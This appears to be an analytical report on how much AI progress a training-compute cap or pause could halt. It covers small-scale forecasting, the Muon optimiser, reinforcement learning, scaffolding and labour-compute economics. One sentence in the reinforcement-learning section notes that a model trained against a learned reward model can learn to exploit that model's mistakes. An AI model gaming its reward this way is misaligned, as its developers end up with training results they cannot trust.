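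Lourie and colleagues then tested where a Transformer's normalisation step should go. The Transformer's inventors put it after each layer's output joins the main signal. Developers now put it before the layer, but they took nearly three years and needed a theoretical analysis to agree on this, and one influential study during that time found the original order better for some translation tasks. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of models of each kind with 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws, and checked them at 134 million. The newer order performed better across the sizes they tested, and the work used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

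The extrapolation beyond those sizes was ambiguous, however. The original order eventually overtook the modern one if each design had its own value of E, but the modern order stayed ahead if both shared the same E. Lourie and colleagues chose the modern order partly because it was easier to tune at every size. This was sensible, but they already knew which order developers had settled on. A developer with a new method and no larger run would have to make the same judgement without knowing what had worked at scale.

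Small models provide very little information about E, which matters most far beyond the data, where the other terms have become small. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate sets of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it. Even with perfect tuning, a forecast over a factor of ten in model size is much more reliable than one over a factor of a thousand.

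### Prediction error and skills

A model's prediction error is much easier to forecast than its individual skills. As models grow, some skills appear suddenly, some get worse, and some get worse before they get better. Lourie and colleagues report that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably in their earlier study from 2025.

Models trained on the same data that reach the same prediction error tend to have the same skills, even if their designs differ. A developer who finds a way to reach a given error with less compute will therefore usually get the associated skills with less compute too, without having to know in advance what they are.

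This link doesn't hold when the data changes. A model trained on textbooks can have a higher error on web text than another model and still be better at physics. The developer then has to compare skills directly, which is unreliable. Better data may explain much of recent progress, so this seriously limits what small experiments can establish. Lourie and colleagues restrict their claims to changes in the model, with the data held fixed.

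After a pause, developers might be able to predict the error of the first larger model quite accurately and still not know which new skills it would have.

### What the GPT-4.5 team described

Epoch AI cites a remark by Alex Paino about innovations that fail at large scale. Paino has seen experiments at sizes that nobody publishes, but he gives no failure rate, and a high rate would be compatible with small experiments being fairly accurate.

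Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas on small models, 10 of the ideas would help in the final model, and each test gives the right answer 80% of the time. The laboratory will accept 8 of the good ideas and 18 of the 90 bad ones. People who work on the final model would then see about 70% of the accepted ideas fail, even though the tests had raised the share of good ideas from 10% to 31%. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise that share to 64%.

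A developer can carry out several rounds like this under a cap, but they won't catch ideas that pass every permitted test and fail only above the cap. It is unclear from Paino's remark how common such ideas are.

*GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from OpenAI's discussion of how it trained the model, quotes a team member saying there were "a number of very large de-risking runs". So OpenAI didn't rely on small experiments alone, even though the team considered predictable test error a defining feature of its approach.

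Some of the team's problems had little to do with the training method. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the run needed more chips than one cluster could provide, so the team had to spread it over several, which required changes to the software used for GPT-4. He said the next tenfold increase would require better ways to keep a run going when parts of the system fail. Another excerpt describes a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss.

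Engineers could practise some of this during a pause, for example by spreading a permitted run over more chips than it needs. But they probably wouldn't find other faults until the first larger run afterwards. That would slow developers' use of the methods they had accumulated during the pause, although it wouldn't make the methods less efficient.

### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

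Muon is an optimiser, a rule for turning the errors a model makes during training into changes to its parameters. Its history shows how a method can move from small experiments to very large runs, and how hard it is to measure whether the benefit remains at the larger scale.

AdamW, the standard optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It keeps a running average of the recent gradients (the directions that would reduce the error), which is also a matrix, M. Any such matrix can be written as

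M = P Σ Qᵀ

where P and Q contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change along each of them. Muon drops Σ and uses P Qᵀ, so that the change is equally strong in every direction. Without this step, a few strong directions would dominate. In practice, Muon approximates P Qᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024. It does well in modded-nanogpt, a public contest in which people race to train a small language model to a fixed error. One track fixes the model and data and counts training steps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this track AdamW took 5,625 steps and a tuned version of Muon took 3,325, about 41% fewer.

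*AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems that appeared when Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried Muon in larger models. The parameters could grow so large that the 16-bit numbers used in training no longer represented them accurately. Muon also works only on matrices, so the remaining parameters still needed Adam, with a separate learning rate.

Moonshot solved the first problem with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. To solve the second, it multiplied each Muon update by 0.2 × √max(m, n), where m and n are the height and width of the matrix. A typical entry of P Qᵀ has size 1/√max(m, n), so the multiplication brings it to 0.2 for a matrix of any shape, about the same as in an AdamW update. Developers could then use the same learning rate for Muon and AdamW.

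*MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot used this version to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens. The training took about 10²³ FLOP. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 with a further variant called MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. DeepSeek and Microsoft have since adopted Muon for DeepSeek-V4 and MAI-Base-2. The changes needed were small. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the multiplier as 0.2 in both Moonlight and Kimi K2, and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4.

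This is good evidence that Muon works in very large runs, but weaker evidence of how much it helps, because a company that trains one model with Muon doesn't find out how good the same model would have been with AdamW.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten newer optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many of the common claims that a new optimiser halves the training needed came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing just the learning rate in one popular recipe for small models made AdamW twice as fast.

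The best new optimisers, including Muon, saved much less when compared with a well-tuned AdamW. They were at most 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A developer who extrapolated this trend to a frontier model would expect no benefit.

Other comparisons, however, found gains that grow with model size. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs only 48 to 52% of AdamW's compute and that this advantage grows slightly with model size. That is close to the twofold gain that Wen and colleagues attribute to weak baselines in many other papers. *Tune the Baseline First* found the same problem with a variant of Muon that changes weight decay during training. Most of the variant's reported gain vanished once the ordinary version was tuned as carefully. The small remaining gain grew with model size, but the largest model tested used only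 15 million parameters at a time.

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its parameters, also seems to matter. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found two other optimisers better than Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that study's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, while their own used at least 0.4 million. Large training runs use much bigger batches. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon beat AdamW on a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them in use at a time, after a trillion tokens of training. AdamW's batch size was 25 million tokens, and Muon's was twice that. Training each model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 35 times as much as the largest runs in the 2025 benchmark, and Muon still had an advantage at that scale.

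The follow-up by Wen, Dang and colleagues offers a reason for the shrinkage. How far a training step turns a matrix depends on the size of the update relative to the size of the matrix. With ordinary weight decay, the matrix grows or shrinks until it reaches a balance set by the learning rate and the decay, so developers control the real step size only indirectly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes both sizes:

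new W = R × normalise(W − η × R × normalise(u))

W is the matrix, R is its size at the start of training, u is the update from Muon or another optimiser, and η is the learning rate. "Normalise" means rescaling a matrix to size 1. How far each step turns the matrix now depends almost entirely on η.

At 1.2 billion parameters, plain Muon gave a speedup of about 10% over AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball gave 20 to 30%, with the gain increasing in longer runs. The best learning rate also varied less with network size, changing by a factor of about 1.4 across the depths and widths tested, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary optimisers. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with an error 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers picked the settings for both by hand.

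If this explanation is right, much of Muon's apparent loss of advantage came from a flaw in how its settings were scaled, and the researchers found and fixed it using models that a cap at the frontier would easily allow. But the smallest experiments would have given them little reason to look for the flaw. In the speed contest, Muon with Hyperball took the same 3,325 steps as tuned Muon and ended with an error of 3.2782 instead of 3.2790, so anyone who screened ideas only by that contest could have discarded Hyperball.

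Muon's savings in training compute also don't always save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data on small language and image models. But AdamW was faster in wall-clock time for language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Better code can reduce this overhead to under 10%, according to the 2025 benchmark. Under a cap on FLOP, a laboratory might accept slower training to get a better model, so a cap could change which optimiser is best.

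### Which changes carry over best

Methods that perform the same calculation more efficiently are the most likely to carry over, because they produce the same trained model. The remaining risk is in the hardware and software, as the GPT-4.5 team found when it moved to several clusters.

Results for changes to the network or the optimiser are the next most reliable, provided that researchers hold the data fixed and tune both versions equally well. They can then compare prediction error directly, and they can find the causes of most of the failures above in small models. Changes to training data are harder to judge because prediction error is no longer a fair measure. Results are least reliable for settings whose best value changes with model size, such as the number of repetitions. Researchers can use small models to find whether the best value rises or falls as models grow, but a developer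 who copies the small model's choice may do very badly.

The public evidence comes from training runs far smaller than those at the frontier. The largest model that Lourie and colleagues trained had 268 million parameters. DataDecide's billion-parameter runs took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, over 100,000 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 72-billion-parameter test of Muon and Ant Group's test of mixture-of-experts were larger, but each was still at least about 2,000 times smaller than a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Laboratories have surely made larger comparisons in private.

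Successful forecasts have also covered fairly small increases in compute. DataDecide used 150-million-parameter models to predict the results of runs with about 44 times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues forecast across a factor of around 64 in compute, if data grew in step with model size. Both results are consistent with the guess that developers need to test within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could use the same kind of forecast to choose methods for a run of several times 10²⁷, keeping a shortlist where the best choice was in doubt. A run a thousand times above the cap would require a longer extrapolation than any of these tests supports.

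## Improving models that already exist

A developer under a cap keeps the models it has already trained. It can train them further, let them reason for longer, or connect them to tools, all without a larger main training run.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The developer starts with a finished model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks that come with tests. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often 16. The program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the developer works out how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

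advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The developer repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a checking program gives the same answer the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. Nobody can write such a program for general helpfulness, so developers train a second model to predict human ratings. The first model can then learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

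Gains on checkable tasks can be large. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025), this kind of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, from 58.2 to 73.8.

Reinforcement learning needed little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute for its main training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

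Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is training, but whether it is frontier training depends on how the rule counts computation. If a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to each run separately, a developer whose main run used the full amount could use another 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, whereas if it applies to the model's total, even an extra 3.75% would exceed it. The rule also has to specify whether the computation used to generate attempts counts. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations to generate a token and about 6 × N to learn from it, so leaving out generation would miss about a quarter of the total, or more if the developer discarded many attempts.

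### Better training environments

An environment consists of a task, everything the model needs to attempt it, and a program that scores the result. For a software task, that could be a copy of a company's code, a terminal and some tests. Building one mostly takes people's time and ordinary computing, so a cap on training FLOP wouldn't affect it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, some of it on environments.

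Fairly small changes to the training tasks can affect a model's performance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The second copy improved on coding tests, though not on everything else.

The scoring rule matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rules for training a small model that answers questions with a search tool. The usual rule, which rewards only an exact match with the right answer, did worst from every random start after equal amounts of training, even when the test was how often the model gave an exact match. Giving partial credit worked better. The experiments ran on a single machine with four chips, so a cap would allow this kind of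 research.

None of these studies converts its gains into an equivalent amount of training compute.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute it would have taken to match early reasoning models without reasoning training. The method is much the same as in Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. It estimates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Across several tests and pairs of models, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to training compute.

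Some of that gain came from training and some from the longer answers that reasoning models write. Users of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can switch extended reasoning off, so Epoch AI could separate the two effects. Each contributed about half on a log scale, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3 from each. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is plausible but a guess. Switching extended reasoning on made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

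Letting a finished model write longer answers isn't training, so a cap on training runs doesn't restrict it. But every answer uses computing power, so a limit on total hardware would. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If prices kept falling at that rate during a pause, users could afford much longer reasoning from the same model.

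Today's strongest models already reason, however, so developers can't get the original tenfold gain again. The important question for a pause is how much more the same approach can improve them. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that post-training was responsible for a good part of recent progress, although developers were also improving their main training runs.

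The improvement is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up on three measures focused on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. In the 2025 analysis, reasoning brought essentially no benefit on about 10% of the benchmarks, and only a small benefit for creative writing and for guessing where someone took a photograph.

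### Tools and scaffolding

A developer can also give a model a tool, such as a web browser or a calculator, or put it inside a program, called scaffolding, that divides up a task, stores notes and prompts the model to check its own work. Neither requires training, although a little extra training often helps a model use a new tool.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques like these. Most of the techniques improved performance on at least one test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

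| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the main run | Compute per use, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 for facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT (web browser) | over 13 for answering questions | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
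| LATS (agent that searches through possible actions) | over 10 for coding | none | about 80× |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 for mathematics | about 0.05% | 200× |

With LATS, for example, GPT-3.5 did better on a coding test than GPT-4 did with simple prompting, although GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train.

These figures are rough estimates based on other people's experiments. Many are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues often knew only that an improved small model had beaten some larger one. The gains were also narrow. Toolformer, for example, did not improve significantly at translation even though it had access to a translation system. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models.

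It would be a mistake to multiply these factors together, or to add them to what a current model can do, because current models have already learned to reason step by step and use a browser. But a compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture everything scaffolding adds. A chatbot alone can't synthesise a chemical, however much compute went into its training. In 2023, though, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and used it to synthesise one.

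### Why the starting model has to be good enough

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, 15% of groups do, and at 0.01%, about one group in 600 does.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can improve a model that never produces a correct answer. All four methods it tried failed, including two that ran with about five times as much computing. All of them worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

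A weak model can also learn the wrong thing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a poor line of reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. If the starting model rarely chooses the good line of reasoning, training reinforces the poor one, and the model gets stuck using it.

This is why some techniques look useless in small models but are valuable in large ones. Davidson and colleagues note that several prompting techniques only work once a model is large enough. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* tested training in which a model learns from its own answers without being told which are right. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH 500 score from 58.2 to as much as 74.6, but it made a 0.5-billion-parameter model worse, and in one version the smaller model collapsed completely.

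Size is only part of the explanation. The search experiment above used a model with 0.8 billion parameters, about half as many as GPT-2, and reinforcement learning raised its average score on seven tests from 0.09 to around 0.3. This model is presumably much more capable than GPT-2 because it trained on more and better text. A developer can therefore use small models today for a lot of this research that would have been hopeless on them in 2019. But the results may not carry over to larger models, because *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* concludes that small models need their own scoring rules.

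Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on main training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their results fit the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C₀)

where R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first try, L is its prediction error after main training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f is higher for models with a lower error. The function g, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, rises with the amount of text T and slightly with the number of parameters N. So a better starting model ends up higher and also improves faster. A language model with a billion parameters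 showed the same pattern in mathematics.

During a pause, L, N and T stay fixed for an existing model. According to the formula, the developer needs ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for each further gain of the same size. The formula applies only before scores level off, and the chess models were tiny compared with frontier models. If frontier models follow a similar pattern, progress from reinforcement learning alone could be fast while it uses little compute, then slow down once each further step requires as much compute as the main training run.

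### Predicting long runs from short ones

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing methods of reinforcement learning, mostly on one model with 8 billion parameters. For each method they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the share it approaches with unlimited training. M is the compute at which it has made half the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

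Methods differ in their ceilings and their speed, so the one that is better after a short run can be worse after a long one. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 and both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and takes 3,000 hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.30 after 1,000 hours but trails by 0.47 to 0.51 after 10,000.

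Khatri and colleagues found that some training choices changed the ceiling on a model's performance, while most others mainly affected how fast it improved. Training on fewer problems at a time gave better results early on but lowered the ceiling. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers for the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

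"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained a model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The results are encouraging, but the forecasts extended to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curves. Some methods also became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a shorter test wouldn't have revealed.

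Forecasts seem less reliable on problems unlike those used in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended them to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics, the main training subject, but much less so for coding and planning.

"Small" here means a shorter run on the same model. Predicting a large model's behaviour from a smaller model is a different problem. With the rest of ScaleRL in place, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the larger one, so a developer who tested only the smaller model might have dropped it.

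A developer with access to a frontier model can avoid this second problem by experimenting on that model directly. It can also do long runs. The 100,000-hour run took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would allow a run more than a hundred times larger.

### Whether the frozen model sets a ceiling

Reinforcement learning may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, the models that exist when a pause begins would limit what developers could achieve with reinforcement learning.

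Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem each time, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a p of 1%, that is 92% for 256 attempts.

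The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved in a school mathematics test. The original model had solved 25 of these, and it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

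Even if this ceiling is real, it can be far above a model's current performance. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts isn't much use to anyone who can't check the answers. Raising its success rate from 1% to 60% would hardly change pass@256, but it would make the model useful for that problem. Yue and colleagues also found that models trained with each of the six methods they compared solved far fewer problems in a single attempt than the original model solved in 256, so there was still a lot of room for improvement below the supposed ceiling.

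Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes exceed this ceiling. Cheng and colleagues usually found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, but on BoxNet, a planning task, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a Qwen model solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the original model would never use it.

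In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, correct moves that the model had given a probability of less than 5% also rose into its top three choices. The training also strengthened some wrong moves, which helps explain why the number of puzzles solved in 16 attempts barely rose for the larger models.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can do, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The method would help the strongest existing model less, because that model has no stronger one to learn from, although human experts could take the teacher's place.

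New abilities seem possible but uncommon. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which only 0 to 1% of the problems in two mathematics tests could be solved by the trained model but not the original, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also points out that the earlier evidence is observational, since nobody had given a model missing knowledge and then checked whether reinforcement learning could make use of it. The public experiments used far smaller models and shorter training than leading laboratories do, so they can't show how much a frontier model could gain.

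### Changes that still need a new main run

The argument that researchers need large scale to find and test new methods is much weaker for changes made after main training, because the large models already exist. A developer can test a new scoring rule, a new set of tasks or a better agent program on its best model. The argument still applies to techniques that need a stronger starting model than any that exists.

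The training cap still limits tests of a new network design, a new optimiser for main training or a new mixture of pre-training text. Developers can't test these changes on a model that has already been trained, so they have to train a new one within the cap.

Davidson and colleagues describe a method that adds a new component to a finished model so that it can look up similar passages while it writes. The extra training took less than 3.3% of the compute of the main run. The method was worth a 43-fold increase in training compute on a collection of Wikipedia articles, but almost nothing on two other tests. Adding parts to an old model can therefore sometimes replace a new run, but not reliably.

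Environments and checking programs built to improve existing models during a pause would still be useful for a larger model afterward. Exact training recipes might not be, since Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training changed the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. But if better starting models gain more from each unit of reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues found, the first larger model after a pause could benefit more from the environments than the models developers built them for.

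## Whether more research labour can make up for missing large experiments

During a pause, existing models could also work as researchers. A laboratory barred from running large experiments could assign more people and more AI systems to plan small ones, study the results and choose what to try next. Whether that would make up for the missing large experiments depends on how research labour and computing power combine to produce better methods.

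### Labour and compute as inputs to research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with a standard formula from economics:

F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

L is the amount of research labour, K is experiment compute, and γ sets how much weight compute gets. Methods then improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ F^λ

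where A is the efficiency of the best methods and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

The most important number for a pause is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep increasing its research effort by adding only one of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the laboratory's research effort.

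The table gives research effort relative to today when compute stays the same, labour changes, and the two have equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Labour | σ = 2 (substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of today's | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Today's | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times today's | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A hundred times today's | 30 | 1.98 |

With ten times the labour, research effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3, in the substitutes case. In the complements case, it is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

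### Companies with slower staff

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary companies with the same total compute but different amounts of labour. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year, while SlowCorp has 800 researchers and a week. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and 200,000 researchers, all as good as the hundred best in the world. Each company gets 10 million H100-years of compute, so AutomatedCorp has one H100 per researcher throughout.

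Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects this should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. They think AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast, and they take this as a reason to expect large gains from a bigger and faster workforce.

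The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. In the table above, when the inputs are complements, a tenfold cut in labour does more harm (0.18 against 0.43) and a tenfold increase brings a smaller gain (1.8 against 4.3). It is therefore consistent to believe that slower staff would be a disaster and that faster staff would help only a little.

The post responds that today's balance of labour and compute isn't special. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and neither input has become useless. A participant in the discussion replied that the scarce input may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. That number didn't grow by seven orders of magnitude, because the largest runs grew too.

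Another participant pointed out that AI companies' working methods suit the labour and compute they have now. If researchers had always been as scarce as they are at SlowCorp, training runs might finish in a day and software would do most of the hyperparameter searches. A company adapted in this way would still progress more slowly than today's companies, but much faster than one that suddenly lost most of its staff time. Similarly, a laboratory at the start of a pause would have routines designed for ever-larger runs and would need time to replace them.

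### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per researcher. The size of that response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. With 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, they estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this result, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

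They then tried a second model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the frontier:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for experiments smaller than a full-size run. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Replacing K with E lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with it.

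The two models give opposite answers from the same spending data because they price experiments differently. Laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. One model uses the price of each operation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for something else. The other model uses the price of an experiment near the size of a training run, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises presumably can't do without it.

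The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every laboratory, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second model is about that number. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

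Including the size of training runs in the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if size made no difference. This is an argument for the second model. However, the assumed ratio puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which could produce part of that change by itself.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. They still found substitutes in the first model and complements in the second when they left out the early years, left out 2024, or analysed DeepMind alone. But when they calculated the price differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements.

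*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls the findings inconclusive. The best test would be for laboratories to give their teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but that would be expensive. A much cheaper test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

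### When the frontier stops moving

Both models have implications for a pause, though neither was designed for one. If the first is right, a laboratory could replace large experiments with more researchers and more small experiments, and a cap on run size would do little to slow the search for methods.

Whether the second model implies much worse prospects for research under a cap depends on how the cap affects E. In ordinary years, research compute and training compute both grow, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays about the same. A cap at the size of today's largest run stops training compute from rising. If a laboratory's research compute kept tripling each year, after two years it could run nine times as many experiments of that size. (Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, though a pause might slow that growth.)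 With σ near zero, research effort could then rise up to ninefold if labour also rose ninefold.

The same result therefore implies that extra labour would be valuable under a cap on run size, even though it suggests that extra labour is useless today. It would be useless under a cap only if the number of experiments also stopped growing, for example because a rule froze the total amount of hardware.

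Participants in the *Slow corporations* discussion considered a company that voluntarily limits the size of its final training run, as a pause would force every company to do. It would aim for about 10²⁵ FLOP and run many experiments near that size, even though it could afford a far larger run. One participant estimated that the company would give up about a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and thought this might be acceptable. Another agreed that if progress were a hundred times faster at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²⁷, a company might as well work at the smaller size.

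The same discussion includes a thought experiment that amounts to a pause starting in 2012, in which compute grew as it did but nobody was allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. One participant thought the extra compute would probably have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments. Another replied that researchers could have searched huge numbers of designs automatically. If the first participant is right, labour would become the scarce input in a long pause, and AI systems that can plan experiments would be unusually valuable.

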